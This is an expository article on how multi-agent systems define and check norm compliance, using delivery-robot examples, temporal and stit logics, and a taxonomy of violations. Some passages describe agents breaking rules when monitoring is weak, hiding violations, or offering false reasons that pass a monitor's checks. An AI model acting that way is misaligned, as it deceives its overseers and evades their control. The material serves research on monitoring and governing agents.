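# Conforming to a norm knowingly and conforming on purpose: norm compliance and norm following in multi-agent systems

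## Norms, artificial agents and three ways of conforming

A multi-agent system is a group of autonomous programs or machines, called agents, that act in a shared environment. Each agent has its own goals, and no central controller decides every move. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes agents as pursuing their tasks by communicating with one another and by using artefacts, which are tools and resources that have no autonomy. In a hospital, for example, the agents could be a fleet of delivery robots, and the artefacts could be the lifts and automatic doors they use.

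Autonomous agents can interfere with each other or with people. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to address this by borrowing norms from human societies. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, found that sociologists use "norm" for rules of behaviour that most of a group considers valid, while legal theorists use it for rules that a ruling body dictates and enforces. Defined broadly enough to cover both uses, a norm is a standard that sets out what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances, and that the agent can violate. An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one.

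The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that a complete prescription indicates whom it binds, what action it concerns, in what circumstances it applies, and whether the action is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. A hospital rule that forbids delivery robots from using a certain ward corridor from 9 to 11 a.m. has all of these parts. Similar rules come up in practice. In *Task-based route of robots in the same fleet (#382)*, cwrx777, a user of the fleet-coordination software RMF, asked how to make one fleet of robots use "clean" routes and lifts when it carries sterile surgical instruments and "dirty" ones when it returns the used instruments.

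### Norms and hard constraints

The last clause of the definition, that the agent is able to violate the norm, separates norms from hard constraints, which remove that option. In the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), Tina Balke and her co-authors illustrate the difference with a railway. A ban on travelling without a ticket is a norm, and people break it. If the railway puts up a fence with a gate that opens only for a valid ticket, nobody can break it any more. Researchers call this regimentation.

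Robot software has ready-made fences. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, a tutorial for a widely used navigation package, shows how to mark areas on a map that robots cannot enter. An engineer who marked the ward corridor in this way would have no need of a norm, or at least no need for the robots to know of one. (The same kind of map layer can also put a weight on an area, so that the route planner avoids it when it can and crosses it when it must. That is closer to a price than to a fence.)

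In a simple enough environment, designers can enforce prohibitions by making violations impossible, but this is harder to do with obligations. A hospital can lock a corridor to keep robots out, but it can't use a lock to make a robot return its used trays by noon. As Balke and her co-authors point out, one would have to force the agent to act, and an autonomous agent makes its own decisions. Designers can instead offer an incentive for acting or a deterrent against not acting.

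Constraints also handle exceptions badly. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the case of a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. They argue that norms, unlike constraints, should tolerate such exceptions, since nobody can write constraints in advance that fit every situation outside a small, controlled environment. A hospital robot with blood for an operating theatre at ten o'clock might be a similar case.

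If agents can violate a norm, the system usually needs a way to detect violations and respond to them. A monitor is the part of the system that observes behaviour and detects violations. In the corridor example, a sensor by the door and a clock would be enough. A sanction is a penalty for violating a norm or a reward for satisfying it.

Whether and how a norm influences an agent depends on the agent's design. One common design is the BDI agent, whose program explicitly represents its beliefs, desires and intentions (the goals and plans it is currently working on). Hollander and Wu reported in 2011 that most agents built to handle norms were of this type. An engineer can inspect such an agent to see whether the norm is among its beliefs, or conformity among its goals. Slavkovik and colleagues want their framework to cover newer AI agents as well, so they assume no knowledge of the internal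 architecture and can use only the agent's behaviour and any reasons it offers.

### Four robots and a corridor

Suppose the hospital bans delivery robots from the ward corridor from 9 to 11. Going through the corridor takes 4 minutes and going round takes 6. If a robot uses the corridor during the ban, the hospital holds it in its bay for 10 minutes as a penalty. At 10 o'clock, four robots have deliveries to make on the far side of the ward. Other things being equal, each takes the quicker route.

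- **Robot U** has a map on which the corridor is missing, and no record of the rule. It takes the long way because that is the only way it has.
- **Robot K** has the corridor on its map and the rule in its memory, but its planner gives neither the rule nor the penalty any weight. It has an errand on the long way, a temperature log to collect by radio as it passes a medicine fridge, and would go there anyway.
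- **Robot P** has no errand. It goes round because the rule forbids the corridor, and would do so without any penalty.
- **Robot S** knows the rule and the penalty. Crossing would cost it 4 + 10 = 14 minutes against 6, so it keeps to the rule in order to avoid the penalty.

All four take the same route in the same six minutes, and the sensor by the corridor door registers nothing. A monitor like the one Slavkovik and colleagues propose would not distinguish them either. It sorts violations into five types, partly by the reasons agents give for them, but labels every event without a violation "Obedient".

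In the plainest sense, an agent conforms to a norm when its behaviour satisfies the norm, whatever the agent knows or wants. All four robots conform in this sense, so distinguishing them requires three further terms.

*Unwitting conformity* is conformity by an agent that does not know that its action satisfies the norm. Robot U is an example. It is physically able to drive down the corridor, so it could violate the rule; it lacks only the information. If an engineer had deliberately deleted the corridor from its map to keep it out, U would behave the same way and be just as ignorant, and the aim of having U conform would be the engineer's.

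*Knowing conformity* is conformity by an agent that knows its action satisfies the norm, whether or not this knowledge moves it to act. A robot can know this in a thin sense if its program holds a correct record of the rule and of the robot's own route, and can work out that the route satisfies the rule. Robot K is the pure case because it has this knowledge but the knowledge has no effect on what it does. P and S also conform knowingly.

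*Purposive conformity* occurs when an agent acts as it does because it aims to conform, either for the sake of conforming or as a means to something else. P conforms for the sake of conforming, and S conforms to avoid the penalty. S qualifies only because it connects the ten minutes with a rule and aims to keep that rule. A robot whose planner stored "14 minutes" for the corridor between 9 and 11, with no record of why, would choose the same route to save the same amount of time, but it would conform unwittingly.

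Every case of conformity is either unwitting or knowing, and never both. Whether it is also purposive depends on what motivates the agent, and purposive conformity does not require knowledge. Suppose P's clock has failed, so P cannot tell whether it is ten o'clock or half past eleven, and P goes round in case the rule is in force. If it is ten, P has conformed on purpose without knowing that the rule was in force.

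### What moves each robot

The differences become visible when something in the hospital changes. The table gives each robot's route when one thing changes and everything else stays the same, except that lifting the rule also removes the penalty for breaking it.

| Robot | As described | Rule lifted | K's errand cancelled | Penalty removed, rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | way round | way round | way round | way round |
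| K | way round | way round | **corridor** | way round |
| P | way round | **corridor** | way round | way round |
| S | way round | **corridor** | way round | **corridor** |

No two rows are alike. K breaks the rule on the first morning without an errand, although it has known the rule all along. S breaks it when the penalty is removed. S would also break it if the penalty fell below 2 minutes, since the 4-minute crossing and the penalty would then total less than 6 minutes. Weak monitoring has the same effect. If the sensor catches a fraction *p* of crossings and S goes by the average time, crossing takes 4 + 10*p* minutes, including the penalty, which is less than 6 when the sensor misses more than four crossings in five.

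In these columns, U is the most dependable of the four. But if an engineer added the missing corridor to its map, intending only to improve its navigation, U would go straight through the ward at ten o'clock.

In most hospitals, a designer can't count on the map, the errands and the penalty staying the same. A designer who could would have no reason to prefer one robot to another, and might as well choose the cheapest to build. Someone who has watched the fleet keep to the rule for a month needs to know what that record depended on to judge whether it will continue next month. K's record depended on the delivery schedule, and S's on the enforcement budget.

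The designer also cares about what happens when the rule ends. After the hospital lifts it, U keeps taking the long way, which wastes an hour over thirty trips in a morning. P switches to the corridor as soon as it learns of the change. If the hospital instead moved the closed hours to the afternoon, P would avoid the corridor then.

P is not the best robot for every purpose. It is harder to build, because it has to recognise the rule, tell when it applies and fit its plans to it. If the corridor will always be closed to robots in the morning, a keep-out zone is simpler and safer. P may also be too obedient. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that acting responsibly sometimes means disobeying a norm. If P's aim to conform outranked all its other aims, it would take the long way round even when carrying blood to the operating theatre.

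The usual classification of agents by what they can do with norms does not capture these differences. Kampik and colleagues distinguish norm-unaware agents, norm-aware agents (which can choose whether to comply) and value-aware agents (which can also help to revise norms by reasoning about the values behind them). U is norm-unaware. K, P and S could all be norm-aware, since the category concerns an agent's abilities, and agents with the same abilities can take the same route for different reasons.

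Some tests of current AI agents have the same structure as the corridor. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for AI planners that act in simulated scenes, sets ordinary tasks that the planner can complete with a plan that either satisfies or violates a social norm. For example, it can reach the goal whether or not it waits its turn, asks permission or uses the crosswalk. The benchmark compares what the planner does with and without a cue about the norm. Like the changes in the table, the cue alters what the planner has been told but not the task.

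### "Compliance" and "following"

Most of the literature uses the terms norm "compliance" and norm "following", but authors use both in conflicting senses. *Tactics for Internal Compliance* (2020), a review of how organisations get people to keep to rules, counts adherence as compliance even if it is unintentional and the person is unaware of it. All four robots, including U, comply by that standard. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also defines compliance without referring to the agent's knowledge or aims. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account Hass (2017) examines in *The Methods of Normativity*, reserves "compliance" for acting for the reason the norm supplies, so only P complies in his sense.

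The meaning of "following" varies as widely. In a book reviewed by Galoob and Hill (2015) in *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance*, Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues use "complying" as the general term and "following" for doing what the norm requires because the norm requires it. By this definition, P follows the rule and S does not. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, use "following" for the behaviour they seek to explain, and respect for the rule is only one of its possible causes, so S follows the rule as much as P does.

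Computer scientists have added further distinctions. *Tactics for Internal Compliance* reports that Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh use "conformance" when an agent's design adheres to the norms and "compliance" when its behaviour does. In *A Deontic Logic of Knowingly Complying*, Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2023) relate compliance to what the agent knows. In their example of a building on fire, an agent with safety training can tell the permitted ways out, by stairs or ramp, from the forbidden one by lift, while an untrained agent regards every way out as equally good. Only the trained agent "knowingly complies". Their definition does not specify whether it takes the stairs because of the rule.

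"Conformity" also has prior associations, since Raz and Brennan both use it for agents who do the right thing for some other reason. It is still the least loaded word, provided that it covers any behaviour that satisfies the norm and the adjectives *unwitting*, *knowing* and *purposive* are used to specify the agent's knowledge and aims. "Compliance" and "following" are then best kept for reporting a particular author's view, along with that author's definition. Without the definition, a statement that a robot complies with hospital rules could describe either P or U, whose map is faulty.

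## Conformity judged by behaviour alone

Most research on norms in multi-agent systems judges compliance by what an agent does. The usual tool is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for stating what must be true at each moment while a system runs. LTL describes a run as a trace, an infinite sequence of states. Each state specifies which basic statements are true at that moment, such as "the corridor is closed" or "the robot is inside the corridor". LTL adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if", such as □ ("at every moment from now on") and ○ ("at the next moment").

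In this notation, the hospital's rule for the ward corridor is

□(closed → ¬inside)

The robot must never be inside the corridor while the corridor is closed. A trace violates this rule if "closed" and "inside" are both true in any of its states.

To write the rule as a formula, the hospital has to decide what the rule means. A robot that enters at 8:58 and takes four minutes to cross is still inside when the ban begins, which makes the formula false. If the hospital objects only to robots entering during the ban, it needs □(closed → ○¬enter), where "enter" is true when a robot has just driven in.

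If the four robots' positions are recorded once a minute from 10:00 to 10:06, "closed" is true and "inside" is false in all seven states. As long as the robots also stay out for the rest of the closed hours, the formula is true of the traces of U, K, P and S. A more sophisticated formula would not distinguish them, because whether a trace satisfies an LTL formula depends only on which basic statements are true at each step, and the four traces are identical if those statements cover only place and time. Adding a statement about the temperature log would distinguish K from the others, but it would not show anything about K's attitude to the rule.

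Compliance can also be checked before a process runs. In *How Do Agents Comply with Norms?*, Governatori and Rotolo (2009) treat compliance as a relationship between two sets of specifications, one for carrying out a process and one for regulating it.

### Stopping before a violation

Formulas can be used to steer an agent as well as to judge it. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a layer for steering an agent, added on top of its existing decision-making. In the paper's example, a search-and-rescue robot joins a new team, where a new norm requires it to tell the other searchers before it leaves a room it has surveyed. The layer blocks actions the robot would have chosen if the norms forbid them, and inserts required actions it would not have chosen, such as sending the message. If every available action would violate a norm, the robot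 stops.

They call a trace weakly compliant if every state and step in it satisfies the norms, and they prove that their layer produces only such traces. They also point out that this guarantees little on its own, since an agent that never did anything would also comply.

A care robot shows what is missing. The family requires it to leave the patient's room immediately when they come in, and the physician requires it to hold a device immediately when asked. The family comes in just as the physician asks. The robot stops, which is weakly compliant, and lets both of them down. In response, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, defined a stronger notion over infinite traces. When the robot has no compliant step left, their model inserts a "stop" step, and this step counts as a violation. An agent is strongly compliant if it has at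 least one trace and every step of every trace satisfies the norms. (In 2013 they had used "strong compliance" for something looser. A trace could come to an end and still qualify, provided that the norms were not then requiring an action that was impossible or that clashed with another norm.)

Not every agent can be strongly compliant with every set of norms. The care robot performs one action at a time, so it can't leave and hold the device in the same step. Norms can also require an action the agent can't perform, or one that another norm forbids. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues proved that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when none of its traces reaches a state where such conflicts rule out every next step.

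Prohibitions alone never cause such a conflict, because the agent can always wait, which the model treats as an ordinary action. Any agent that runs the layer is therefore strongly compliant with a set of norms that only forbid actions. The version of the corridor rule about entering is such a norm. A robot that stayed in its bay from nine to eleven would be strongly compliant with it even though it delivered nothing.

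Strong compliance covers all the traces an agent can produce. If we apply this test to the four robots without the layer, K fails if the model includes mornings without an errand, and S fails if it includes mornings without a penalty. U and P both pass. Their behaviour differs only after the hospital lifts the rule, and by then every route is compliant. So a definition based on behaviour can require reliability, but it can't distinguish a robot that aims to keep the rule from one whose map happens to make it impossible to plan a violation.

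In both papers, the aim to conform comes in before the definition of "compliant" applies and is not part of it. The 2013 paper assumes that the agent has already decided to follow the norms. The 2015 paper sketches an architecture in which the agent first reasons about whether to adopt a norm, a decision that other researchers have modelled in detail. The layer has one of P's characteristic features: if the set of norms is empty, the agent goes back to making its own choices, so a robot with this layer would return to the corridor once the hospital lifted the ban. U has no such layer, but its trace satisfies the definition just as well.

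### Planning around obedient and disobedient partners

Agents that share an environment also need to predict whether others will comply with the norms. Alternating-time temporal logic, an extension of temporal logic to several agents, can express that a group of agents has a strategy that guarantees some outcome whatever everyone else does. Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, added assumptions about how far the group and everyone else comply. They defined seven types of compliance. At one extreme, a group violates no norm that applies to it or to any part of it; at the other, it violates all of them. A middle type allows any behaviour.

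In their example, two trains are at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for one. Each train can wait or go. If both go, they crash, and if both wait, nothing changes, so neither can guarantee a safe passage by itself. Two norms then come into force: the trains must not enter together, and train 2 must not wait while train 1 has yet to go through. If train 1 assumes that train 2 will follow its own norm, it can wait, let train 2 pass and then go. If it assumes that train 2 will break that norm, it can go at once. Both trains get through either way. Train 1 can therefore plan equally well whether its partner reliably obeys or reliably disobeys, without needing to know why.

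All seven types are properties of sequences of states, which don't record the actions that agents perform. A change of state counts as a violation if the forbidden action could have produced it, whatever the agent actually did. If a porter pushes a delivery robot into the closed corridor, and the model records only that the robot was at the door and is now inside, the robot counts as having disobeyed. Knobbout and Dastani saw this as a threat to agents' autonomy, and they identified classes of norms whose violation stays within the control of the agents they address. They left agents' goals and preferences to future work.

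### Sorting violations by their reasons

Researchers take more interest in an agent's reasons when it breaks a norm than when it conforms. Slavkovik and colleagues define obeying purely by behaviour, as acting in accordance with what the norm prescribes, but they define disobedience as *intentional* violation. A violation is unintentional if the agent did not know there was a norm to consider.

They distinguish four types of disobedience:

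- **Direct disobedience.** The agent hopes that nobody will notice, or considers the gain worth the sanction. A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner.
- **Norm exception.** The agent can justify the violation and expects no sanction. A robot guide dog refuses the command to go forward because a car is running the red light.
- **Civil disobedience.** The agent breaks the norm publicly in order to change it. Activists post images of breast self-examination on a platform that bans explicit content, and accept being banned.
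- **Trolling.** The agent wants the sanction. A driverless car always speeds because its owner wants everyone to know that they can afford the fines.

The types differ in how the agent explains its behaviour, whether it wants an audience and how it regards the sanction. The institution, which monitors and enforces the norms, responds differently to each type.

| Violation | Argument offered | Publicity | Sanction | Institution's response |
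|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | none | hides | wants to avoid it | sanctions, and reviews its monitoring |
| Exception | justification | indifferent | wants to avoid it | waives or reduces the sanction |
| Civil | explanation | wants to be seen | accepts it | sanctions, and records a case for reform |
| Troll | none | wants to be seen | seeks it | sanctions, and ignores it when considering reform |
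| Unintentional | excuse | indifferent | wants to avoid it | responds mildly, and explains the norm better |

Slavkovik and colleagues propose assigning these labels through a pipeline with three stages: monitor, classify and respond. For each event, the monitor determines which norms apply and whether the behaviour breached any of them. If it did, the system checks that the agent's argument is relevant to the breach, fits the recorded account of what happened, and does not conflict with reliable evidence. An argument that passes can lead to a waiver, which makes the case an exception.

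The classifier tests the remaining cases in a fixed order. If the agent's excuse passes, the classifier labels the violation unintentional. A violation counts as civil disobedience if the agent declared it publicly, explained it as a protest and showed itself ready to accept the sanction. It counts as trolling if the agent declared it, offered no argument, and showed signs such as boasting and seeking the sanction. The classifier labels all other violations direct disobedience.

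The pipeline classified U, K and S as "Obedient". Suppose that the next day U has the corridor on its map, K has no errand and S faces no penalty, so all three drive through the ward at ten o'clock. U can argue that it had no record of the rule, and its memory confirms this, so the pipeline classifies its violation as unintentional. K and S have no acceptable argument, so the pipeline classifies their violations as direct disobedience.

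The order of the steps explains the difference. If there is no breach, the algorithm closes the case before reaching any step that deals with reasons. The record of an event has a field for the agent's argument, but the field can hold only a justification, an explanation, an excuse or a refusal to give one, so it has no place for a reason for obeying.

This is odd, because the same paper gives its agents reasons for obeying. In a worked example, an agent on the platform decides whether to post a banned image in protest. It has two reasons to obey, which are to avoid a ban and to preserve the general expectation that users comply. Robot S would recognise the concern about the ban, while the concern for general compliance is closer to P's. The considerations against obeying have a total weight of 5 and those in favour have 4, so the agent posts the image. With slightly different weights it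 would have obeyed, and the institution would not have recorded which consideration made the difference.

Other authors also distinguish kinds of violation but not kinds of conformity. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, distinguish accidental non-compliance (a message fails, so an agent never hears about the rules) from deliberate non-compliance, which can be rational or irrational. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) separates inadvertent violations, which bring the agent no benefit, from strategic ones, which do. Logicians have even formalised degrees of guilty mind. Yet an agent that never heard about the rules can also conform to them by accident, and an agent that breaks rules whenever it benefits will still conform when a violation would bring it nothing.

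The asymmetry has a practical reason. An institution has to decide how to respond to a violation, and the agent's reasons affect that decision, whereas conformity usually calls for no response. But Slavkovik and colleagues regard unintentional violations as a symptom that agents don't know what the norms are or whom they bind. U's conformity is a symptom of the same problem, and it can be observed before any robot has driven through the ward.

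### The case for judging behaviour

In many systems, an outsider can observe only the agents' behaviour. *Executable specification of open multi-agent systems* (Artikis and Sergot) describes open systems as ones where the agents come from parties with competing interests and their internal states are not accessible. A port where several companies run delivery robots would be an example. The port authority would have little use for a definition of compliance that depended on each robot's aims, because it could not observe them.

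The same is true of many agents built on large language models. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write for companies that use such models without access to their code or weights. In their method, a labeller (which can be a small language model) reads the agent's inputs and outputs and marks which basic statements are true. A separate program then checks the sequence of labels against an LTL formula. For example, if the rule is that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives, the company complies whether it pays after a day or after several months. They found that small models used as labellers matched or outperformed leading language models that judged compliance by themselves.

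Their system can also predict violations and intervene by changing the agent's inputs or replacing its outputs. These interventions reduced violations and largely preserved the agents' task performance. An agent's clean record can therefore be due to the monitor. If the monitor replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, the outcome satisfies the rule even though the agent was about to break it.

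Coordination gives a further reason to look only at behaviour. Ågotnes and colleagues model a set of norms as a set of forbidden transitions between states, and ask whose compliance is enough to achieve the designer's objective. In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. The norm is that an agent holding everything it needs must release it all on its next turn, and the objective is that every agent keeps getting what it needs. The objective is met if *a*, *b* and at least one of *c* and *d* comply. Both *a* and *b* have to comply because either could otherwise keep the printer forever, and one of *c* and *d* has to because together they could otherwise hold on to both scanners. The result would be the same if *c* released its scanner because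 of a software bug.

Asking agents for their reasons might not help much either. Suppose the hospital extended the pipeline so that conforming robots also had to explain themselves, and K claimed it went round because of the rule. K would pass the checks as easily as P, because its claim would be relevant, would fit the account of what happened, and would not be contradicted by the door sensor or the clock.

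These are good reasons to *test* compliance by behaviour, at least when the system is open, but weaker reasons to *define* it that way. A hospital that owns its robots can read their programs and find the difference between K and P. The coordination argument also assumes that certain agents will comply. Train 1 needs some basis for its assumption about train 2, and a clean record alone does not provide one, just as it does not for the hospital's fleet.

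### Obedience, conformity and compliance

In *Three kinds of normative behaviour* (2012), Elsenbroich and Xenitidou take the categories of obedience, conformity and compliance from social psychology and argue that existing simulation models of social norms cover the first two but not compliance. They blame this on too much attention to agents' behaviour and too little to what agents know.

Xenitidou and Elsenbroich, in *Construct Validity and Theoretical Embeddedness of Agent-based Models of Normative Behaviour*, distinguish conformity, obedience and compliance, and use "conformity" for something much narrower than behaviour that satisfies a norm. Conformity is yielding to the perceived pressure of a group by copying what its members do and believe. Obedience is a response to an order, or to a norm that an authority enforces, for example by punishment. Compliance is acting in line with a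 request or a norm while being able to consider other options, and possibly while privately disagreeing. For example, someone who wears a suit to work but would never otherwise choose formal clothes is complying.

Xenitidou and Elsenbroich illustrate the gap with two well-known simulations. In Robert Axelrod's, agents choose whether to cooperate or defect, and whether to punish defectors at some cost to themselves. The norm of cooperation collapsed over time, and became stable only when agents also punished those who had failed to punish. They class this as a model of obedience because the threat of punishment keeps agents in line. In Joshua Epstein's simulation, which they class as a model of conformity, agents adopt the norm that is most common among their neighbours, and check fewer neighbours as long as they find agreement. Xenitidou and Elsenbroich knew of no model of compliance, though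 they thought the agent architecture EMIL-A came closest.

The complaint is about social simulations, but it also applies to the trace-based definitions. Whether a trace satisfies a formula does not depend on whether the agent considered any alternative. But the three categories are less helpful for sorting the robots. S responds to a penalty, which looks like obedience, but it also compares two routes and chooses one, which is how Xenitidou and Elsenbroich describe compliance. P considers the corridor and decides against it, so it complies, but so does the reluctant wearer of the suit, who may only want approval. The categories depend largely on where the pressure comes from (a group, an authority or a request), not on whether the agent aims to satisfy the norm.

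Adding knowledge to the models would not be enough either. It would distinguish U from the other robots, but not K from P, because both know the rule. Xenitidou and Elsenbroich also require intentionality, meaning that the agent deliberately decides whether to comply, and K has never made such a decision.

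## Knowing that one's action conforms

An agent can know that a norm exists without knowing that it currently applies, and it can know both without knowing that its own action satisfies the norm. Three hospital robots each lack one of these pieces of knowledge. At half past nine, all three are driving outside the closed corridor.

- **Robot U** has no record of the rule.
- **Robot C** has the rule in its memory, but nobody adjusted its clock when summer time began. The clock reads 8:30, so C believes that the corridor is still open. It takes the long way because its charging point is there.
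- **Robot L** knows the rule and the time, but it has lost track of its position. It is in a service passage that runs parallel to the ward corridor, and its sensors cannot tell the two apart.

U and L conform without knowing it. C is a borderline case. The long way satisfies the rule at any hour, and C has the information to work this out, so it knows that its action satisfies the rule. But it does not know that the rule required anything of it at half past nine, and it would have driven through the ward if its charging point had been somewhere else.

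If L is trying to keep out of the corridor and has chosen the service passage as its best guess, it conforms on purpose without knowing whether it has succeeded. This is also a clearer case of conforming on purpose without knowledge than P's was when its clock failed, because P knew that the long way could not break the rule.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) has separate formulas for believing that a norm exists, believing that its condition holds and believing that it is in force. The paper works with beliefs and treats knowledge as true belief. In its example, an emergency vehicle comes up behind a driverless car. One norm requires the car to move right, and another forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. If the car believes that the second norm exists and that a cyclist is there, it also believes that moving right is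 forbidden. If the car has no record of that norm, moving right can be forbidden without the car believing that it is.

Engesser and Ciabattoni assume that an agent is always right about its own decision, so Robot L has no counterpart in their model. This assumption is reasonable for a car deciding whether to steer right, but not for a robot that can't tell which passage it is driving along.

They also count violations in two ways, objectively (by the facts) and subjectively (by the worst case the agent cannot rule out). Suppose the penalty is 1 for failing to make way and 2 for moving towards a cyclist. A car that can't tell whether a cyclist is there will stay where it is, since moving could bring the larger penalty. If there is no cyclist, the car has broken the norm to make way when it could have moved without penalty. The two counts agree when the agent's beliefs are true and the norms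 depend only on what it believes, as in "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". A hospital could word the corridor rule in the same way, so that a robot with a failed clock would at least know what the rule required.

Logicians usually define knowledge from an observer's point of view. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Extending interpreted systems with some deontic concepts*, call this a bird's-eye view. Their example is a cryptographer who needs to find out whether an agent has enough information to decipher a message, regardless of whether it has done so. They contrast this with explicit knowledge, which agents are aware of and use in their decisions. By the observer's definition, robot K knows that its route satisfies the corridor rule. It is doubtful that the robot knows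 this explicitly, since its planner gives the rule no weight. Knowing conformity, as defined here, requires only the observer's kind of knowledge.

With this definition, what an agent knows depends on which situations the modeller includes. If the corridor rule exists in every situation in the model, then even robot U "knows" the rule. To represent U's ignorance, the modeller has to add a situation in which the hospital has no such rule and U's memory is exactly the same.

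### Knowingly doing

Stit logic is a logic of action built on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". It represents time as a branching tree. Each complete path through the tree is a history, and several histories can pass through the same moment. An agent's choice at a moment narrows these down, and the choices of other agents determine which of the remaining histories comes about. The formula [a]φ, "agent *a* sees to it that φ", is true if φ holds in every history that *a*'s choice leaves open. A robot that turns away from the ward sees to it that it is outside the corridor, but not that the corridor is empty, since another robot could drive in.

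Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'*, uses a version in which actions take effect at the next moment, and adds an operator Kₐ for what agent *a* knows. Agent *a* *knowingly* sees to it that φ if

Kₐ[a]φ

An agent *a* knows that it sees to it that φ exactly when "*a* sees to it that φ" is true in every situation that *a* cannot distinguish from the actual one. A situation is a moment together with a history. If it were only a moment, the agent could know facts about its surroundings but not which choice it was making.

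In Broersen's example, a train passenger who unknowingly has a dangerous infectious disease sits down next to someone and fatally infects them. The passenger saw to it that the neighbour was infected, and could have avoided this by sitting elsewhere, but did not infect them knowingly. Broersen concludes that the passenger has not committed a guilty act. He remarks that agents do far more things unknowingly than knowingly. Someone who knowingly sends an email also brings about many effects they are unaware of.

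Knowing what one is doing isn't enough for acting deliberately. A man thrown off a building may know that he is about to land on a passer-by, but he has no alternative. Broersen therefore adds a condition about alternatives, in two versions. In the stronger one, the agent knows that the outcome was not already settled. In the weaker one, it merely does not know that the outcome was settled. Robot U has no corridor on its map, so it does not know that it could have driven in, and it stays out deliberately only in the weaker sense.

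### Degrees of guilt

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a forbidden act. American law recognises several degrees of culpability, which Broersen lists from highest to lowest: acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and strict liability, for which the state of mind is irrelevant. His logic does not represent goals or intentions, so he leaves out acting purposefully. He treats negligence as a form of strict liability, because a negligent agent is liable whatever it knew.

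He represents the remaining degrees as violation conditions of different obligations. He uses a special statement V, "a violation has occurred". In the simplest case, an agent ought to see to it that φ if, whatever happens, failing to do so brings about a violation:

O[a]φ = □(¬[a]φ → [a]V)

The box means "in every history through this moment". The formula expresses strict liability because it has no knowledge operator. Broersen gets the other degrees by changing the condition on the left of the arrow. For recklessness it becomes ¬Kₐ[a]φ (the agent does not knowingly ensure φ), and for acting knowingly it becomes Kₐ[a]¬φ (the agent knowingly ensures the opposite).

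If φ is "the robot is outside the closed corridor", the three obligations give different verdicts on a lost robot such as L.

| Obligation | Knowingly drives in | Lost, drives in | Lost, stays out | Knowingly stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | violation | violation | none | none |
| Recklessness | violation | violation | **violation** | none |
| Acting knowingly | violation | none | none | none |

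A robot that stays out by luck violates the obligation in the second row, because it did not know that its action would keep it out. The monitors that label every event without a breach "Obedient" would give the opposite verdict. The violation also conflicts with Broersen's informal ranking, in which strict liability is the most demanding because it allows no excuses. In his formulas, the recklessness version is more demanding, and he notes that it implies the strict one.

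An intermediate version covers an agent that knowingly fails to ensure φ. For instance, a robot might park against the corridor door with its brakes off, knowing that a passing trolley could push it through. It would be liable even if no trolley came. The same holds under strict liability, and Broersen points out that an agent can't escape such an obligation by leaving others to bring about the right outcome.

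None of these formulas requires the agent to know about the obligation itself. Broersen defines a second set to cover this knowledge, in which an agent that fails to do what it ought to do also *knowingly* brings about a violation. He separates knowledge of the obligation from knowledge of the action because not knowing what one was doing can be a legal excuse, but not knowing the law traditionally is not.

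Knowing conformity needs both kinds of knowledge, and Broersen's language can express them together, although he does not discuss this formula:

Kₐ(O[a]φ ∧ [a]φ)

To know that its action conforms, an agent must know that it ought to see to it that φ and know that it is doing so. Robot L fails the second part. Robot U passes the second part by the observer's definition, since it is on the long way in every situation compatible with its memory. It fails the first part because some of those situations have no rule. Robot C fails the first part if that part applies to the present moment, as Broersen's obligations do. Robots K, P and S pass both parts.

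### Having to do what one cannot knowingly do

Knowledge can also create obligations. A robot that learns that a patient has fallen may acquire a duty to call a nurse. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan develop a logic for such obligations in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*. Broersen points out that if agents ought to do only what they can knowingly do, an agent may also acquire an obligation by learning how to do something.

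A puzzle by John Horty and Eric Pacuit shows that this condition is easy to violate. In the version in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019), someone places a coin on a table and hides it from an agent. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. A correct bet wins €10, and anything else wins nothing.

Horty's logic assigns a value to each history, and an agent ought to bring about whatever all of its best available actions have in common. The best action is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. In both cases the best action wins, so the agent ought to win. Since this is true in both of the situations it can't tell apart, the agent knows that it ought to win. But it doesn't know which bet wins, so although it can win, it cannot do so knowingly.

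Ramírez Abarca and Broersen resolve this by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. An objective obligation depends on which action is best given how the coin actually lies, and a subjective one depends on how the actions compare in every situation the agent cannot rule out. Each bet is at least as good as not betting in both situations and better in one, but neither bet is better than the other in both. So the agent subjectively ought to bet, but it has no subjective obligation to win. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, state the general principle that an agent can knowingly do anything it subjectively ought to do.

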